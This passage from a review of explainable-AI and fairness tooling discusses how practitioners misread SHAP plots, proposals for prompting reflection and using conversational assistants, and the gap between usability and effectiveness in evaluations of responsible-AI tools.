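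The effects on accuracy and satisfaction therefore went in opposite directions. A company that asked users which design they preferred could easily pick the one that led to worse decisions.

The apartment-price experiments described earlier also offer some support for this approach, since both estimating the price first and getting a warning removed most or all of the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula. A toolkit could display similar warnings, but only for problems its designers had anticipated and the software could detect.

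Participants in those experiments were laypeople judging individual cases, and the people Buçinca and colleagues studied were also judging individual cases, whereas a practitioner reading a SHAP plot is trying to find out what a model has learned. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose applying the same principle to explanations, arguing that people understand a model less well if they see an explanation before they have had a chance to reflect. They base this argument on a theory of how people in organizations make sense of surprising events, and present it as a proposal rather than a test.

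A notebook could ask users to sketch how income should vary with age before it displays the plot. Most people would draw a smooth curve, so the spike at 38 would contradict what they had just drawn. This might make the spike harder to explain away, but they still might not check the data. Several experts in the 2026 Titanic study formed hypotheses before looking at SHAP, and they blamed the tool when the plots looked odd.

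*Sensible AI* also suggests showing users similar cases with different predictions, and having colleagues review a case separately before they discuss it. Separate reviews could make people more likely to question the spike, since they wouldn't have heard a colleague's explanation for it. But they would take more staff time, which is often short in fairness and interpretability work.

Designers might be able to predict some mistakes before they recruit study participants. *CoAX* (2026) describes a computer model of how people interpret SHAP and LIME explanations, based on the idea that people remember earlier examples and have limited mental capacity. The model simulated users' decisions well, and is intended to help improve explanations and teach people to use them. A designer could use such a model to reject a confusing layout early, but would still have to test the replacement on people.

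The effect of training is harder to assess because most of the studies gave every participant a tutorial, which left no untrained group for comparison. Many participants still misread plots or computed every available fairness metric, so a short tutorial evidently isn't enough.

### Explanations in conversation

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct interpretations that go beyond what an explanation supports, whereas a caption under a chart gives every reader the same warning, whatever they concluded. Suppose the manager of the online shop described earlier asks whether a SHAP chart proves that delivery times don't matter. A good assistant would reply that the model doesn't use delivery records, so the chart can't show whether delivery times matter, and would suggest comparing customers whose parcels were late with those whose parcels were on time.

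Language models can hold such a conversation and can also turn SHAP values into sentences. The sentences are easier to read than the numbers, but mistakes in them are also easier to believe. Suppose a model starts from a 30% chance that a person has a high income, and the person's age has a SHAP value of +0.85 in log-odds. Age then raises the chance to about 50%, an increase of 20 percentage points. A summary that says age "raises the chance by 85%" would be wrong, and the user would no longer see the log-odds unit that might have led them to question it.

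An assistant could also rationalize a plot for the user. If asked to explain the spike at 38, a language model might reply that many people get a major promotion in their late thirties. The user could then over-trust both the plot and the assistant's well-written explanation of it.

An AI assistant that sees only the plot can do little more than interpret it. An agent that can run code on the data can count the people at each age, or calculate a fairness metric and report how many people are in each group. This could expose the actual fault, but the user would need to see the counts to know that the agent had checked.

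In the earlier study of AI agents that classified skin lesions, the right fairness steps in the agents' code did not make the results fairer. A practitioner who delegates this work to an agent would therefore still have to check the results for each group.

To find out whether an assistant reduces misreading, researchers could give practitioners a model with planted faults and have some use SHAP alone and others use SHAP with the assistant. They would count the faults each group found and measure confidence separately. Some of the assistant's answers should be wrong, to test whether people notice. An assistant that helped when it was right could still do harm overall if people also accepted its mistakes. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't show the difference, because people may like a fluent assistant equally well whether it helps or harms overall.

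### Tests of usability and tests of effectiveness

Few evaluations of these and similar tools test whether the tools change the models that people build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analyzed 37 publications about 27 tools, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. It distinguishes usability, how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, whether using it causes the intended change in practice.

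Most of the evaluations were about usability. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and at least three of those covered workshop guides, not software. The evaluations were often small, and most studied one person using a tool alone. Nine publications reported workshops, seven reported follow-up surveys, and three relied on the developers' own experience using their tool.

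Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates found in late 2022, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. They also used only public documents, and companies may have run unpublished tests. Madaio led both checklist studies, and the researchers acknowledge that they have developed such tools themselves, so the criticism applies partly to their own work.

Usability and effectiveness can conflict. In the differential privacy test, for example, DiffPrivLib was both the highest-rated tool and the most misused. A tool that is easy to use may encourage people to rely on it too much, and one that fits existing habits may fail if those habits are the problem.

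To test whether a tool is effective, Berman and colleagues recommend first listing the steps by which it is supposed to produce its benefit, so that researchers can check each one. For a fairness toolkit, the steps might be that a practitioner measures the right disparity, recognizes that it matters, persuades the team to act, and ends up with a model that treats people better. A laboratory study can test the first two steps. The other two depend on managers, deadlines and colleagues, so researchers would have to observe teams at work to test them.

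It would be difficult to test whether a tool leads to better results. If researchers randomly assigned it to some teams, they could be more confident that it caused any difference, but teams change their methods and software during a project. If companies volunteered instead, those that already cared about fairness would be the most likely to take part, and their better results might have little to do with the tool. Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as a better result. For the fairness checklist, they could count how often teams delayed a release or changed a design after a concern, but they would also have to find out whether the change helped the people it was meant to protect.
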